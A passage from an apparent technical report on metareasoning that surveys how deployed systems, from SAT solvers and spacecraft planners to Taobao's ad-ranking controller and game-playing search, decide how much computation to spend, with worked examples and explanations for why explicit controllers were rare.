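| Policy | Average time to a solution |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 500.5 s |
| Restart after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4… seconds | About 2.2 s |
| Restart after every second | 2.0 s |
| Recognise a bad attempt after 0.1 seconds and restart | 1.1 s |

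The second policy follows a sequence that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. They proved that if the distribution of a solver's run times is known, the best policy is a single fixed cutoff. If the distribution is unknown, their sequence takes longer than the best cutoff by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the solution time. The sequence does well here partly because its basic unit happens to match the length of a good attempt.

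The last row assumes perfect prediction, which no real system has. Eric Horvitz, Henry Kautz and their colleagues showed in 2001 that some prediction was possible. They recorded a solver's early behavior in many attempts at the same kind of puzzle, then trained a statistical model to predict whether a new attempt would be long or short. In 2002 they used such predictions to decide when to restart, and reported shorter average solution times than with fixed cutoffs. This kind of restart policy meets the first three conditions because it compares the expected time to finish the current attempt with the expected time to start again, but theirs remained a research system.

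The solvers that engineers used had simpler rules. MiniSat, which many later solvers built on, adopted Luby's sequence, with 100 contradictions as the basic unit. Glucose, a successful descendant from 2009, scores each rule it learns from a contradiction by how useful the rule is likely to be. It restarts when the last 50 rules score clearly worse than the average so far. Glucose responds to the progress of the search, much as Stockfish does, but it doesn't predict how long the current attempt will take, so it is another compiled policy.

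Prediction worked better for choosing between solvers. No single solver is fastest on every formula, so researchers at the University of British Columbia built SATzilla, which chooses from a collection of them. SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a short fixed time, which is enough to solve easy formulas. If they fail, it measures features of the formula, such as its size and how its variables are connected, and uses them to predict how long each solver would take. It then runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. At the 2007 international SAT competition, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze against solvers that mostly used a single method.

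SATzilla arguably meets the first three conditions too. All the solvers would give an equally good answer, so the fastest has the highest net value. A later version also predicted whether the measurement itself would take too long and, if so, used a default solver. SATzilla usually makes its main choice only once, but the test doesn't require a controller to keep revising its decision.

Evidence of its outside use is again weak. The developers released the code, and the competition organisers ran it on problems that other people had submitted, including industrial ones. That goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, but there is no clear evidence that chip designers or software companies relied on it for everyday work.

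### Planning on spacecraft

Spacecraft have slow processors and often face deadlines, so they seem well suited to metareasoning. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, gives the example of a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. Planning for longer may lead to a better decision, but it uses power, and the storm could damage the rover in the meantime. The paper expresses the penalties for planning and acting in the same units, as the test requires. Its experiments used synthetic problems, and the planners that NASA flew limited their computation in other ways.

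Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods in May 1999, scheduled planning like any other activity. Each plan reserved time for making the next one, but the designers decided how much.

The Earth Observing-1 satellite had a planner called CASPER from 2004 until the mission ended in 2017. When other software on board detected an event such as a volcanic eruption in the satellite's images, CASPER changed the schedule to observe it again. Instead of planning from scratch, CASPER repaired conflicts in the existing plan, for example by moving one of two observations that needed the camera at the same time.

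Even so, a change could take tens of minutes on the satellite's processor, which ran about eight million instructions per second. The designers therefore had software on the ground prepare most of the schedule, CASPER revise it in orbit, and a simpler program run stored scripts when a response was due within seconds. CASPER also left alone any activity that was about to start, so that it would not still be revising a plan the satellite was already carrying out. These are fixed limits and compiled responses, and no public account appears to describe CASPER comparing the benefit of another repair with the time it would take.

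The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, uses a similar shortcut when it drives itself. It ranks many possible paths with a quick estimate, then runs a slower safety check on the most promising ones in order until one passes. Checking the rest might reveal a better path, but the rover does not calculate whether that would be worth the time.

Perseverance also has a planner for its daily activities, although this did not enter regular use until 2023, after the period in question. The planner takes activities in order of priority, fits each into the schedule if it can, and doesn't reconsider earlier choices. The number of activities therefore limits how long the planner can run. Staff on Earth have more time and faster computers, and they can use simulations to choose priorities that work well with this method, so in effect most of the search takes place before the rover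 receives its instructions.

None of these missions is known to have tested an explicit controller against the rule it used. NASA would also have had reason to prefer a fixed limit. Engineers need to know in advance how long flight software can run, and a planner is harder to check if its running time depends on its own estimates.

### Taobao's advertising system

The clearest counterexample is the advertising system on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. When a shopper opens a page, the system picks out candidate advertisements and narrows them down, then uses a large model to predict how likely the shopper is to click on each one that remains. This last stage takes a lot of computing power. Engineers used to give every request the same quota of advertisements to score, even though some requests bring in far more revenue than others.

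Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DCAF*, describe a controller that sets a separate quota for each request. It chooses the quota with the highest value of

expected revenue − (price of scoring one advertisement × number of advertisements scored).

Suppose the price is 0.01 and the controller can choose to score 100, 200 or 400 advertisements.

| Advertisements scored | Cost | Valuable request: revenue | Net | Ordinary request: revenue | Net |
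|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | **4.0** | 1.5 | **0.5** |
| 200 | 2.0 | 7.0 | **5.0** | 2.1 | **0.1** |
| 400 | 4.0 | 8.0 | **4.0** | 2.4 | **−1.6** |

The valuable request gets 200 and the ordinary one gets 100. Scoring 400 would bring in the most revenue from either request, but the extra computing power would be worth more elsewhere.

A separate program sets the price using records of past requests. It tries a price, works out which quota each past request would have received, and adds up the total. If the total is over budget, the program raises the price, and if the total is under budget, it lowers the price. Jiang and colleagues prove that this search finds the best price, provided that scoring more advertisements always raises revenue but each one adds less on average. If traffic doubles, the budget for each request halves and the price rises. At a price of 0.03, the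 system would score only 100 advertisements for the valuable request in the example.

The controller itself has to use little computation, so it estimates revenue with a simple linear model. Jiang and colleagues also suggest reusing information calculated in earlier stages. The controller caps the quota and lowers the cap automatically when responses slow down or requests start to fail. In a test with an eightfold jump in traffic, the cap kept failures low, while the old system failed to answer some requests.

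Alibaba tested the controller on live traffic from 20 to 30 May 2020 against the old system, which used equal quotas. With the same amount of computation, revenue per thousand advertisements shown rose by 0.42 per cent and the click rate by 0.91 per cent. In a version of the test that kept revenue about the same to save computing power, the system scored 25 per cent fewer advertisements and its use of graphics processors fell by 20 per cent.

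Jiang and colleagues don't give margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the small revenue gain is. The savings in computation are much larger and less likely to be due to chance. The company was reporting on its own system, but it also chose to run its main advertising traffic this way. The savings were smaller than in simulations, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to their simple model for estimating revenue.

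DCAF passes all four parts of the test. While running, it estimates how much revenue further computation would add for each request. It subtracts the cost of that computation in the same units and uses the result to set how many advertisements it scores. Advertisers and shoppers outside the project use the system every day.

DCAF counts as an explicit controller rather than a compiled policy, for the same reason as Boddy and Dean's courier robot. It calculates the price beforehand but combines it with a fresh estimate for each request. It sets the quota once and does not reconsider it while scoring. This still meets the test, but it makes DCAF a simpler controller than Protos.

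DCAF brought explicit control of computation to a large commercial system before large language models, and the claim that such control was rare has to allow for similar systems. Jiang and colleagues treat the problem as one of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. They do not cite Horvitz, Russell or any other work on metareasoning, so a search for deployed controllers only in that literature would miss DCAF. Other companies with expensive ranking models had the same reason to save computation, and some may have built something similar without publishing it.

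SATzilla and Jikes RVM weaken the claim less because, although both had outside users, neither is known to have been used much for everyday work. The chess programs, HotSpot, the common satisfiability solvers and the spacecraft planners support the claim. Their designers all knew computing time was scarce and controlled it with rules they had worked out beforehand.

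## How much could a controller gain, and what did it cost?

A fixed time limit can be almost as good as perfect control. Suppose a computer plans a delivery route while the van waits in the depot. After t seconds, the quality of the route is 1 − e^(−t/10) on a scale from 0 to 1, and each second of waiting costs 0.01. The 10 is the planner's *time constant*: every ten seconds, the planner closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect route. The net value of planning for t seconds is

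net value = 1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.01t.

The planner should stop when another second would add less than 0.01 to the quality, which happens after about 23 seconds and gives a net value of 0.670. A fixed limit of 20 seconds would give 0.665. A perfect controller would therefore gain 0.005, which is the value lost by waiting half a second. If the controller took longer than that to decide, the company would be better off without it.

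A designer would need only a few trial runs to find a good time limit. Any limit between 16 and 32 seconds gets within 5 per cent of the best result, because near the best stopping time the gain from extra quality almost equals the loss from extra waiting.

Now suppose half the routes are quick to plan, with a time constant of 2 seconds, and half are slow, with a time constant of 30 seconds.

| Policy | Quick routes | Slow routes | Average |
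|---|---|---|---|
| Best single limit, about 15.6 seconds | 0.844 | 0.249 | 0.547 |
| Quick routes stop at 7.8 seconds, slow ones at 36.1 | 0.902 | 0.339 | 0.620 |

The single time limit is too long for the quick routes and too short for the slow ones. Stopping each kind of route at its own best time gains 0.074, about 15 times what perfect control gained when every route was alike.

To get this gain, the controller has to identify which kind of route it is planning. If it can measure quality, it can do this within two seconds, because a quick route will have reached 0.63 and a slow one only 0.06. If identification takes 15 seconds, the average falls to 0.594, and if it takes 30 seconds, the average falls to 0.519, which is worse than the single limit. A controller that classifies routes immediately but gets one in three wrong scores 0.545, which eliminates the gain. Adapting helps when cases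 differ a lot and the controller can identify the difference early and with little computation.

### The metareasoning gap

Lin and colleagues, who gave the example of the rover in the sandstorm, proposed a way to measure how much a system could gain. Their *metareasoning gap* is the expected cost of following the system's initial rule of thumb, divided by the expected cost under the best mixture of thinking and acting. A gap of 1 means there is nothing to gain. Calculating the best mixture is infeasible, so they calculated an upper limit on the gap by assuming that the system could find the best plan without planning adding to the cost.

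One test of a controller used grids of 100 by 100 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner in strong winds. At each step, the agent could either move or plan, and both carried a penalty. The agent stayed in place while planning, except in two of the grids, where the wind carried it along.

| Grid | Upper limit on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of planning varies between tests | 10.5 | Controller beat the best simple rule at every price |
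| Price of moving varies between tests | 11.3 | Controller beat the best simple rule at every price |
| Planning and moving are very expensive at the start | 8.6 | Controller did well by planning elsewhere |
| Wind moves the agent while it plans, and recovery is hard | 3.8 | Little gain; one to three rounds of planning were nearly optimal |
| The same, with a helpful wind along the top row | 1.8 | Controller did much better than in the previous grid |

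The simple rules included planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start and planning with a fixed probability at each step. Lin and colleagues tried many settings for these rules and found that the best one changed from grid to grid, while their controller needed no tuning. This is an advantage for a system that will face unfamiliar problems, but it matters less to a designer who knows what problems to expect and can find a good setting by trial and error.

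In the fourth grid, the controller sometimes planned for too long. The wind would carry it to a square it had never visited, where it had no record of how fast its estimates were improving, so it planned again and drifted further. A limit of three rounds would have prevented this.

The last two grids also show a weakness in the measure. The helpful wind lowered the gap at the starting square but raised it at many others, so the figure of 1.8 understates how much the controller could gain. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap at the start isn't an ideal guide.

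The gap can also exaggerate the case for a controller, because it compares the best policy with the initial rule of thumb rather than with a good fixed limit. A large gap shows that thinking is valuable, but a fixed limit may capture most of that value. In the delivery example, a company would score 0 with no planning, 0.547 with a single fixed limit and 0.620 with perfect control. The fixed limit therefore provides 88 per cent of the improvement.

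### How much time the controller takes

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Learning to select computations* that "the costs of metareasoning often outweigh the resulting improvements in object-level reasoning." They set out to build a controller that would improve reasoning enough to justify the computation it used.

Their method uses the fact that the benefit of a computation, including anything the system might usefully do afterwards, usually lies between two simpler quantities, the myopic value below and the value of perfect information above. The controller takes a weighted average of these and a third quantity, the value of knowing everything relevant to that particular computation, and then subtracts a cost. A learning program sets the weights beforehand. On a test with two to five options, the method achieved 99.1 per cent of the best possible score, while the myopic rule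 achieved about 91 per cent.

Callaway and colleagues then applied the method to an imaginary emergency. A tornado is approaching, and a manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Each simulation run on the supercomputer predicts whether the tornado will badly damage one city. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits, so the manager should evacuate a city whenever its chance of serious damage is above 5 per cent.

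The estimate for each city starts at 10 per cent. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5 per cent, where evacuating and staying are equally good. A second lowers it to about 3.3 per cent, which makes staying the better choice. A myopic controller would assign no value to the first simulation, so it would evacuate every city without running any. The weighted average avoids this mistake because it includes some of the value of later simulations.

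With 10 cities, the controller took about one millisecond to choose each simulation, and with 30 it took about three. Callaway and colleagues cautiously allowed 3.6 seconds per choice, more than a thousand times as long. Even then, the manager could run 95 simulations instead of 96 if each took 15 minutes. Using the controller led to better decisions than splitting the simulations evenly among the cities, however long each simulation took. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10.

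An even split is a weak baseline, though, because it keeps simulating cities whose outcome is already clear. A simple rule that skipped those cities would also take almost no time to run, but Callaway and colleagues didn't test one. Their experiment shows that a controller's running time can be trivial, but not that the manager needs to estimate the value of each simulation.

The overhead was trivial because a weather simulation takes so long. In Russell's Othello program, examining a position took so little time that choosing one could easily take longer. Callaway and colleagues found in further tests that their controller remained useful only when the computations it chose among took much longer than choosing between them.

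The controller may also need information the system doesn't already have. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) studied planning problems in which actions sometimes fail, such as steering a car around a race track or a submarine towards sunken treasure. The planner worked in up to 20 rounds, and after each one the controller decided whether to keep planning or act. But the planner produced only a rough estimate of how good its current plan was, and getting an accurate one required simulating the plan many times.

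One version of the controller measured the plan's quality after every round, which increased the computation needed for planning by between 50 and 100 per cent. In the treasure problems, it learned to stop very early because of this. A second version estimated quality as the midpoint of the planner's upper and lower bounds, which took almost no extra computation but was often badly wrong. The most successful version learned from earlier problems how good the final plan was likely to be, and didn't measure its quality during planning. Budd and colleagues didn't compare any of these versions with stopping after a fixed number of rounds, so it is unclear how much even the best one gained over a simple limit.

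Experiments often leave out the controller's own running time. Budd and colleagues measured planning by the number of states the planner visited, and Lin and colleagues counted planning and moving but not the calculations used to choose between them.

*Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) used a similar measure for a planner that could slow down before a difficult decision, like a driver slowing to read a map before a motorway exit. On simple grids with turns that couldn't be undone, it reached the goal sooner than a planner that always moved at full speed. The extra calculation grew only in proportion to the number of available actions, but the comparison counted search steps, so it left out the time this calculation took. Cserna and colleagues cautioned that not every kind of problem would benefit.

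### A network that chooses how long to plan

*Finding the Time to Think*, a June 2026 preprint by Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that adapting can beat a fixed limit. They started with game-playing programs that combine a neural network with a search of possible moves, then trained a second, much smaller network, the *gate*, to choose how long each search should run.

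Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris kept running while the program searched. The gate could choose a search of one to four frames, and until the search finished, the program played the moves its main network suggested without searching. The program also played Hex and Go with a limited clock. The table compares the gate with the best single search length for each game.

| Game | Best fixed search | Gate |
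|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (average score per game) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (average score per game) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The improvement was about 10 per cent in Pac-Man and 11 per cent in Snake, but 65 per cent in Tetris. Adaptation suits Tetris because its positions differ in how much search they need. On a nearly empty board, almost any reasonable placement will do, and the gate chose the shortest search. On a crowded board, where a misplaced piece does lasting damage, it usually chose a longer one. The best fixed search lasted three frames. Like the 15.6-second limit for delivery routes, this was a compromise that suited neither kind of position, and the gate never used it.

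In Hex and Go, the fixed searches had an extra disadvantage because Muppidi and colleagues averaged the scores over five clocks, and no single search length could suit them all. The longest clock allowed nearly 14 times as much search as the shortest. A fairer comparison is with a rule that spends most of its time in the middle of the game, which they tuned separately for each clock. In Go, this rule scored 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the gate. In Hex, the best simple rule was always to run the longest search, which scored 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the gate. The gate was still ahead, but tuned rules like the ones in tournament programs should be tested more thoroughly.

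The gate added negligible running time, because one pass through its small network takes far less time than a search. Muppidi and colleagues also ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, so that delays occurred in real time. The scores stayed close to those in simulation.

These results came after the period this report covers, so they can't explain what designers believed in the 1990s. They show that large gains were available on some tasks but not others. A designer who tried adaptive control on a task like Pac-Man in 1995 might not have thought a 10 per cent improvement justified a new component, especially if a faster computer was due the following year.

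### Learning how fast answers improve

A controller needs an estimate of how much further computing is likely to improve the result. In the delivery example, someone had to measure the quality curve, 1 − e^(−t/10), which describes only one planner on one kind of route. A different planner, or a city with a different road layout, would require new measurements. A faster computer would also change the time constant.

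Real performance profiles are also less tidy than this one because, as Budd and colleagues point out, solution quality rarely improves smoothly. In their treasure problems, the planner might make small improvements to a route to a nearby treasure for many rounds, then suddenly find a better treasure further away. A controller that extrapolated from the last few rounds would stop just before that jump in quality.

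An average over past runs can hide the differences that make control worthwhile. If the delivery company averaged its quick and slow routes into one profile, a controller using that profile would choose the 15.6-second limit every time. The controller needs a separate profile for each kind of route and a way to tell which one applies. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) similarly note in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that a fully rational controller has to base its predictions on the features of the case at hand.

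Learning these predictions can take a lot of computing. Budd and colleagues trained their race-track controllers on 300,000 steps and their treasure controllers on 600,000. At 20 steps per problem, that equals running the planner to its limit on 15,000 race tracks or 30,000 treasure hunts. If the race-track controller then saved a tenth of a full run on each new problem, it would have to solve 150,000 problems before it had saved as much computing as its training used. A company might accept this if computing is cheap overnight and delays are expensive during the day. Training a controller makes little sense for software that solves a few hundred problems a year.

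Muppidi and colleagues had to do a similar job by hand. They measured how playing strength and running time grew with search length, then picked a few lengths with clearly different tradeoffs. The lengths that suited Hex didn't suit Go, so they chose a different set for Go.

Lin and colleagues avoided training by using bounds that their planner already calculated. They assumed that the next round of planning would tighten the bounds by no more than the last one had. This approach depends on a planner that provides such bounds and makes fairly steady progress. Budd and colleagues worked on problems where the planner usually needed several rounds to find any solution, so they expected Lin and colleagues' controller to detect no improvement after the first round and stop planning.

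### Putting a price on time

The controller also needs a measure of the harm from delay, which can be easy to get. In Muppidi and colleagues' games, the score already reflects that harm, because a ghost catches Pac-Man if the program thinks for too long. The gate learned how much delay mattered from the results of its games, so nobody had to specify it. Taobao's controller could use revenue as its measure, but Protos depended on a physician's estimates.

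Setting the wrong penalty for waiting can easily cancel the benefit of precise stopping. Suppose that all delivery routes have a time constant of 10 seconds and that the true penalty is 0.02 per second, but the company has set it to 0.01 in the controller. The controller will stop at 23 seconds with a net value of 0.440, whereas stopping at 16 seconds would have given 0.478. The loss of 0.038 is more than seven times what perfect control gained over the 20-second limit. A fixed limit also assumes a penalty, at least implicitly, but a designer can choose the limit by looking at results and asking whether users seem impatient.

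For each problem, Budd and colleagues drew a new penalty on thinking, and their controller usually stopped sooner when the penalty was high. When they withheld the penalty and other facts about the problem from the controller, it did worse in the treasure problems than when they removed any other component.

### Why perfect control is impractical

Even with exact profiles and prices, finding the best way to divide computing time can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. In those five hours it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. A sixth hour would change the whole schedule, because the company could then save 4 units by spending all six hours on the third city, whose planner makes little progress at first. Conitzer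 and Sandholm proved that problems of this kind are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate is at least as hard, and choosing a sequence of tests to identify the state of the world can be harder still.

These results concern the worst case. The newspaper company could almost instantly compare every whole-hour split of five hours among three cities. Dividing the time is also easy if returns always diminish, as Boddy and Dean had shown for their courier robot. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that returns don't always diminish, because many algorithms have a setup phase with no improvement or make new progress when they switch methods. They add that their results aren't an argument against metareasoning, since approximate methods may still work well.

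Lin and colleagues found a different obstacle. They proved that the perfect controller for a planning problem is at most polynomially harder to compute than the plan itself, but working out the perfect decision may require running the planner to the end, which leaves no planning time to save. Looking only a few steps further ahead hurt performance because errors accumulated with each predicted step.

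### Working out the decision in advance

The pioneers addressed slow metareasoning by doing most of it beforehand, as in Horvitz's stored policies. Russell and Wefald called this *compilation*. Furcy (1999), summarizing a chapter of their 1991 book, explains it as replacing one kind of knowledge with another so that a system reaches the same decision faster. A fully compiled system maps what it senses directly to an action, without predicting outcomes or calculating utilities.

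Russell and Wefald wanted designers to use compilation at the metalevel as well as the object level. They expected a good system to combine compiled rules with explicit calculation, partly so that it could keep learning. Such a system might follow a rough rule at first and replace it with a more precise one if time allowed.

For the delivery company, the compiled policy is a two-entry table that allows 8 seconds of planning for quick routes and 36 for slow ones, so the company only has to recognise the type of route. This policy scores 0.620, the same as perfect control to three decimal places. Adapting to the route gains 0.074 over the single limit, but estimating the value of computation at run time adds nothing more.

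Budd and colleagues found something similar on their race tracks. They removed the controller's information about the planner's progress, which left it mainly with facts about the problem, such as the car's top speed and the penalty for thinking. Its average performance barely changed. In that case, knowing what kind of problem it faced was nearly as useful as monitoring the computation.

Muppidi and colleagues' gate is also a compiled policy. Training adjusts the network to favour search lengths that lead to good results, and during play it picks a length without estimating the value of each one. The gate outperformed every fixed search, but it gets only a partial grade under the test for deployment.

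Explicit calculation has an advantage when conditions combine in too many ways to list. If a route has time constant τ and the penalty for waiting is c per second, the best time to stop planning is τ × ln(1/(cτ)), or zero if cτ is 1 or more. If the penalty rises to 0.04, the formula gives about 5 seconds of planning for quick routes and none for slow ones. The two-entry table would still assign 36 seconds to slow routes. A bigger table could cover both penalties, but ten route types and ten penalties would require 100 entries.

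### When control rules slow a program down

Compiled control has its own drawback, which Steven Minton studied in the 1980s with a problem-solving program called PRODIGY. Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, describes how PRODIGY used *explanation-based learning* to learn control knowledge from experience. A program that learns this way works out why a choice succeeded or failed, then turns the explanation into a general rule for similar choices.

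Each rule might save a long search, but the program has to check whether the rule applies. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) say that a rule is worthwhile only if it saves more time in total than the program spends checking it. Suppose a rule always gives correct advice and saves 50 milliseconds whenever it applies, but takes one millisecond to check. If it applies once in every 100 decisions, the program spends 100 milliseconds on checks to save 50, so the rule makes the program slower.

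This became known as the *utility problem*. Minton warned in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988) that control knowledge learned this way may not be useful in practice. PRODIGY therefore evaluated the costs and benefits of the rules it learned, unlike most earlier systems of this kind.

Deciding which rules to keep was itself difficult. *COMPOSER*, a later paper on the utility problem, reports tests of five ways to choose them, including PRODIGY's. The results cast doubt on the value of nonrecursive control knowledge, which had received a lot of research attention.

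The utility problem is worst when a program keeps adding rules, because each new rule adds another check. A neural network like Muppidi and colleagues' gate largely avoids this. Further training changes the numbers inside the network but not its size, so the gate takes no longer to run as it learns more.

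## Which explanation best fits the record?

Computing power became millions of times cheaper between 1990 and 2020, so explicit controllers may have been rare because programs no longer needed to save computation. It is also plausible that controllers improved too little on simple rules, that the knowledge they needed was too hard to get, that operators needed predictable running times, or that the applications failed for unrelated reasons. If any of these explanations is right, controllers should appear in some kinds of software and not in others.

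| Explanation | Where controllers should appear | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Computing became cheap | Wherever computing stayed scarce | Spacecraft and large online services |
| Too little gain over simple rules | Where cases vary in ways that a simple rule misses | Tournament games, Taobao |
| Knowledge too hard to get | Where ordinary records supply the estimates | Jikes RVM, Taobao, chess |
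| Need for predictable running times | In software without strict deadlines | Satisfiability solvers |
| Applications failed | In successful products | Intellipath, the Office Assistant |

### The price of computing

The Gordon Bell Prizes are annual awards for high-performance computing, and for many years one of them went to the calculation with the best ratio of speed to price. The winners provide a rough price series. The figures below are in dollars per gigaflop, the price of enough hardware to do a billion arithmetic operations a second. The last row is the launch price of a graphics card divided by its maker's stated top speed.

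| Year | Hardware | Dollars per gigaflop |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Intel parallel computer at Oak Ridge | 1,250,000 |
| 1997 | Two clusters of Pentium Pro PCs | 50,000 |
| 2000 | Bunyip, a cluster of Pentium III PCs | 920 |
| 2009 | A cluster of graphics cards in Nagasaki | 8 |
| 2020 | GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card | 0.02 |

The prizewinners solved different problems, and the prices aren't adjusted for inflation, which roughly halved the value of the dollar over the period. The 2020 figure also leaves out the rest of the computer and assumes a speed that real programs seldom reach. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the price would have fallen by a factor of about five million, halving about every 16 months. Programs that couldn't divide their work among many processors gained far less.

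If falling prices were the main reason for the lack of controllers, deployed systems should have used them around 1990 and dropped them later. But the clearest deployed example, Taobao's, dates from 2020, when computing was cheapest. In 1989, Protos had a 12-second wait for each subproblem, but nobody put it into use then.

The price of one operation is a poor guide to scarcity, though, because programs use more operations as the price falls. Taobao's advertising model strained its servers even though each operation cost almost nothing. In chess, programmers used the extra computing power to search deeper. Callaway and colleagues point out that Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5, while Kasparov considered about three. A program with that much hardware can win without being very selective about which positions it evaluates. But time on a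 chess clock stays scarce however fast computers become, because the opponent's computer gets faster too.

Spacecraft are a harder test because they benefited little from the fall in prices. Their processors have to withstand radiation, and the main one on the Perseverance rover runs at no more than 200 MHz, while ordinary desktop processors run at several thousand. If scarcity were enough to produce controllers, some mission should have used one, but none is known to have done so. Large online services fit the prediction better, but the only evidence is one published system.

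A narrower version of the explanation works well for some products. Budd and colleagues note that designers can ignore the problem when computation takes negligible resources compared with the actions it informs, or when a system can do all its planning before it starts work. Intellipath meets the first condition, because a few hundred multiplications were trivial even for a 1990 computer. But Intellipath had never been short of computing power, so the later fall in prices made no difference to it.

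### Gains over simple rules

Protos scored no better than a simple threshold rule in six of its nine published comparisons, and only slightly better in the other three. Comparisons like these are the best evidence that controllers improved performance too little. Researchers are more likely to publish a controller that works than one that doesn't, so the typical gain was probably even smaller.

A designer who knows how fast an agent's world will change can choose a simple rule in advance for when the agent should reconsider its plan. Schut and Wooldridge describe a 1991 experiment by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent tries to reach holes that appear and disappear. A "bold" agent finished each plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly, and the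 bold one did better when it changed slowly. The cautious agent's performance also fell more when planning took longer. A controller is more useful when the rate of change is unknown or varies.

This explanation fits tournament games fairly well. Programmers tested time rules over thousands of games and captured much of the benefit of adapting to the position without estimating the value of computation. The explanation also fits Taobao, where requests differ greatly in value and a single quota wastes computing power on the ordinary ones.

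Some results count against it. The modified Go program that Hay and colleagues tested clearly beat ordinary UCT at one setting, but no leading program is known to have adopted their method. The developers of Jikes RVM found that an explicit calculation worked better than their earlier threshold.

More computing can also reduce the gain. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, his doctoral thesis under Russell, Hay used reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to train a program that chose which simulations to run in the board game Hex. Training started from UCT and produced policies that outperformed it when the number of computations was small. The Go program's advantage likewise shrank when both sides had very large numbers of simulations. Cheaper computing may therefore have indirectly discouraged the use of controllers, because programmers could run so many simulations that choosing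 them well mattered less.

### Knowledge that came free

A controller for an anytime algorithm usually needs a performance profile, and building one can require solving thousands of sample problems beforehand. Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, say that this preparation and the assumptions that come with it limit the practical use of existing methods. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, add that the preparation makes the methods less accurate. They propose instead to predict an algorithm's progress while it runs. Schut and Wooldridge had earlier criticised Boddy and Dean's scheduling method for needing a lot of information in advance and coping badly with even minor changes in the environment.

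Learning from scratch can take a lot of data even on a small problem. Callaway and colleagues trained a general-purpose neural network to choose simulations when there were only two to five possible actions. After five million practice steps, covering more than 200,000 problems, it scored 0.58 on average, slightly less than the 0.60 of the myopic rule, which needs no training. Their own method came close to the best possible score with far less practice because they gave it formulas for the value of information. A designer therefore needs either a lot of data or a good theory of the problem.

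The systems that passed the test for deployment, or came closest to it, avoided much of this work. Taobao already recorded its advertising revenue, while Jikes RVM and SATzilla only had to compare running times. Unlike Protos, none of them needed an expert to say how bad a delay would be.

Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what this explanation predicts. Chess is the main exception. Its programmers can automatically generate hundreds of thousands of test games, each with a clear result, and they used this plentiful knowledge to tune compiled policies. The small gain from metareasoning over a tuned rule therefore explains their choice better than the difficulty of getting knowledge, which they didn't face.

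### Why certified software needs a time limit

Software that flies an aircraft usually runs as a set of tasks on a fixed timetable, and each task must finish within its slot. Developers therefore calculate a *worst-case execution time*, an upper limit on how long a task can take with any permitted input. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, requires developers to verify worst-case timing. Airbus used a program called aiT to calculate these limits for the A380's flight-control software.

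Testing alone isn't enough because the tests may miss the slowest case. An analysis program like aiT instead works from the machine code:

1. It maps every possible route through the task.
2. It finds the largest number of times each loop can repeat, or asks the programmer for a limit.
3. It models the processor and its memory to find the longest time each block of instructions could take.
4. It finds the route with the highest total time.

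Suppose a planning task has a slot of 10 milliseconds. It takes 1 millisecond to set up, then improves a plan up to 20 times, taking 0.4 milliseconds each time. In the worst case it takes 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 milliseconds, so it fits.

Suppose the developers replace the limit of 20 with a controller that continues while another improvement is worth the time. The analysis program can no longer find a limit for the loop. The developers can restore the limit of 20, but if the controller takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision, the worst case becomes 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11 milliseconds, which is too long. They would have to lower the limit to 18, so the most difficult plans would get two fewer improvements than before.

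On an easy problem, the controller might stop after five improvements and finish in 3.5 milliseconds. But the timetable has to reserve all 10 milliseconds, because the next problem might be difficult. The computer can use the spare 6.5 milliseconds for background work or to save power, but it can't reserve them for another task that needs a guaranteed slot. The need for predictability therefore removes much of the benefit of stopping early.

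The need to meet a deadline doesn't rule out flexible computation altogether. Around 1990, Jane Liu and her colleagues developed *imprecise computation*, which divides a task into a mandatory part with guaranteed time and an optional part that improves the result if time remains. A controller could manage the optional part without causing a missed deadline. Taobao's system also had to respond on time, and its engineers combined the controller with a cap on how many advertisements the system could score.

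The need for predictability may explain why nobody put an explicit controller into flight-control software, but it explains little elsewhere. Widely used chess programs, satisfiability solvers and HotSpot also did without one, although they had no certified deadlines to meet. Even in space, CASPER's planning took a variable amount of time, sometimes tens of minutes, while a simpler program handled urgent responses.

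### Successful products without controllers

Protos and Guardian never reached routine use, so their controllers were never tested with customers. Failures like these probably aren't the general explanation, because controllers seem to have been rare in successful products too. Intellipath sold to pathologists for years, Vista reached Mission Control, and engineers throughout the chip industry used satisfiability solvers. None of these products is known to have had an explicit controller, apart from possible exceptions among the solvers.

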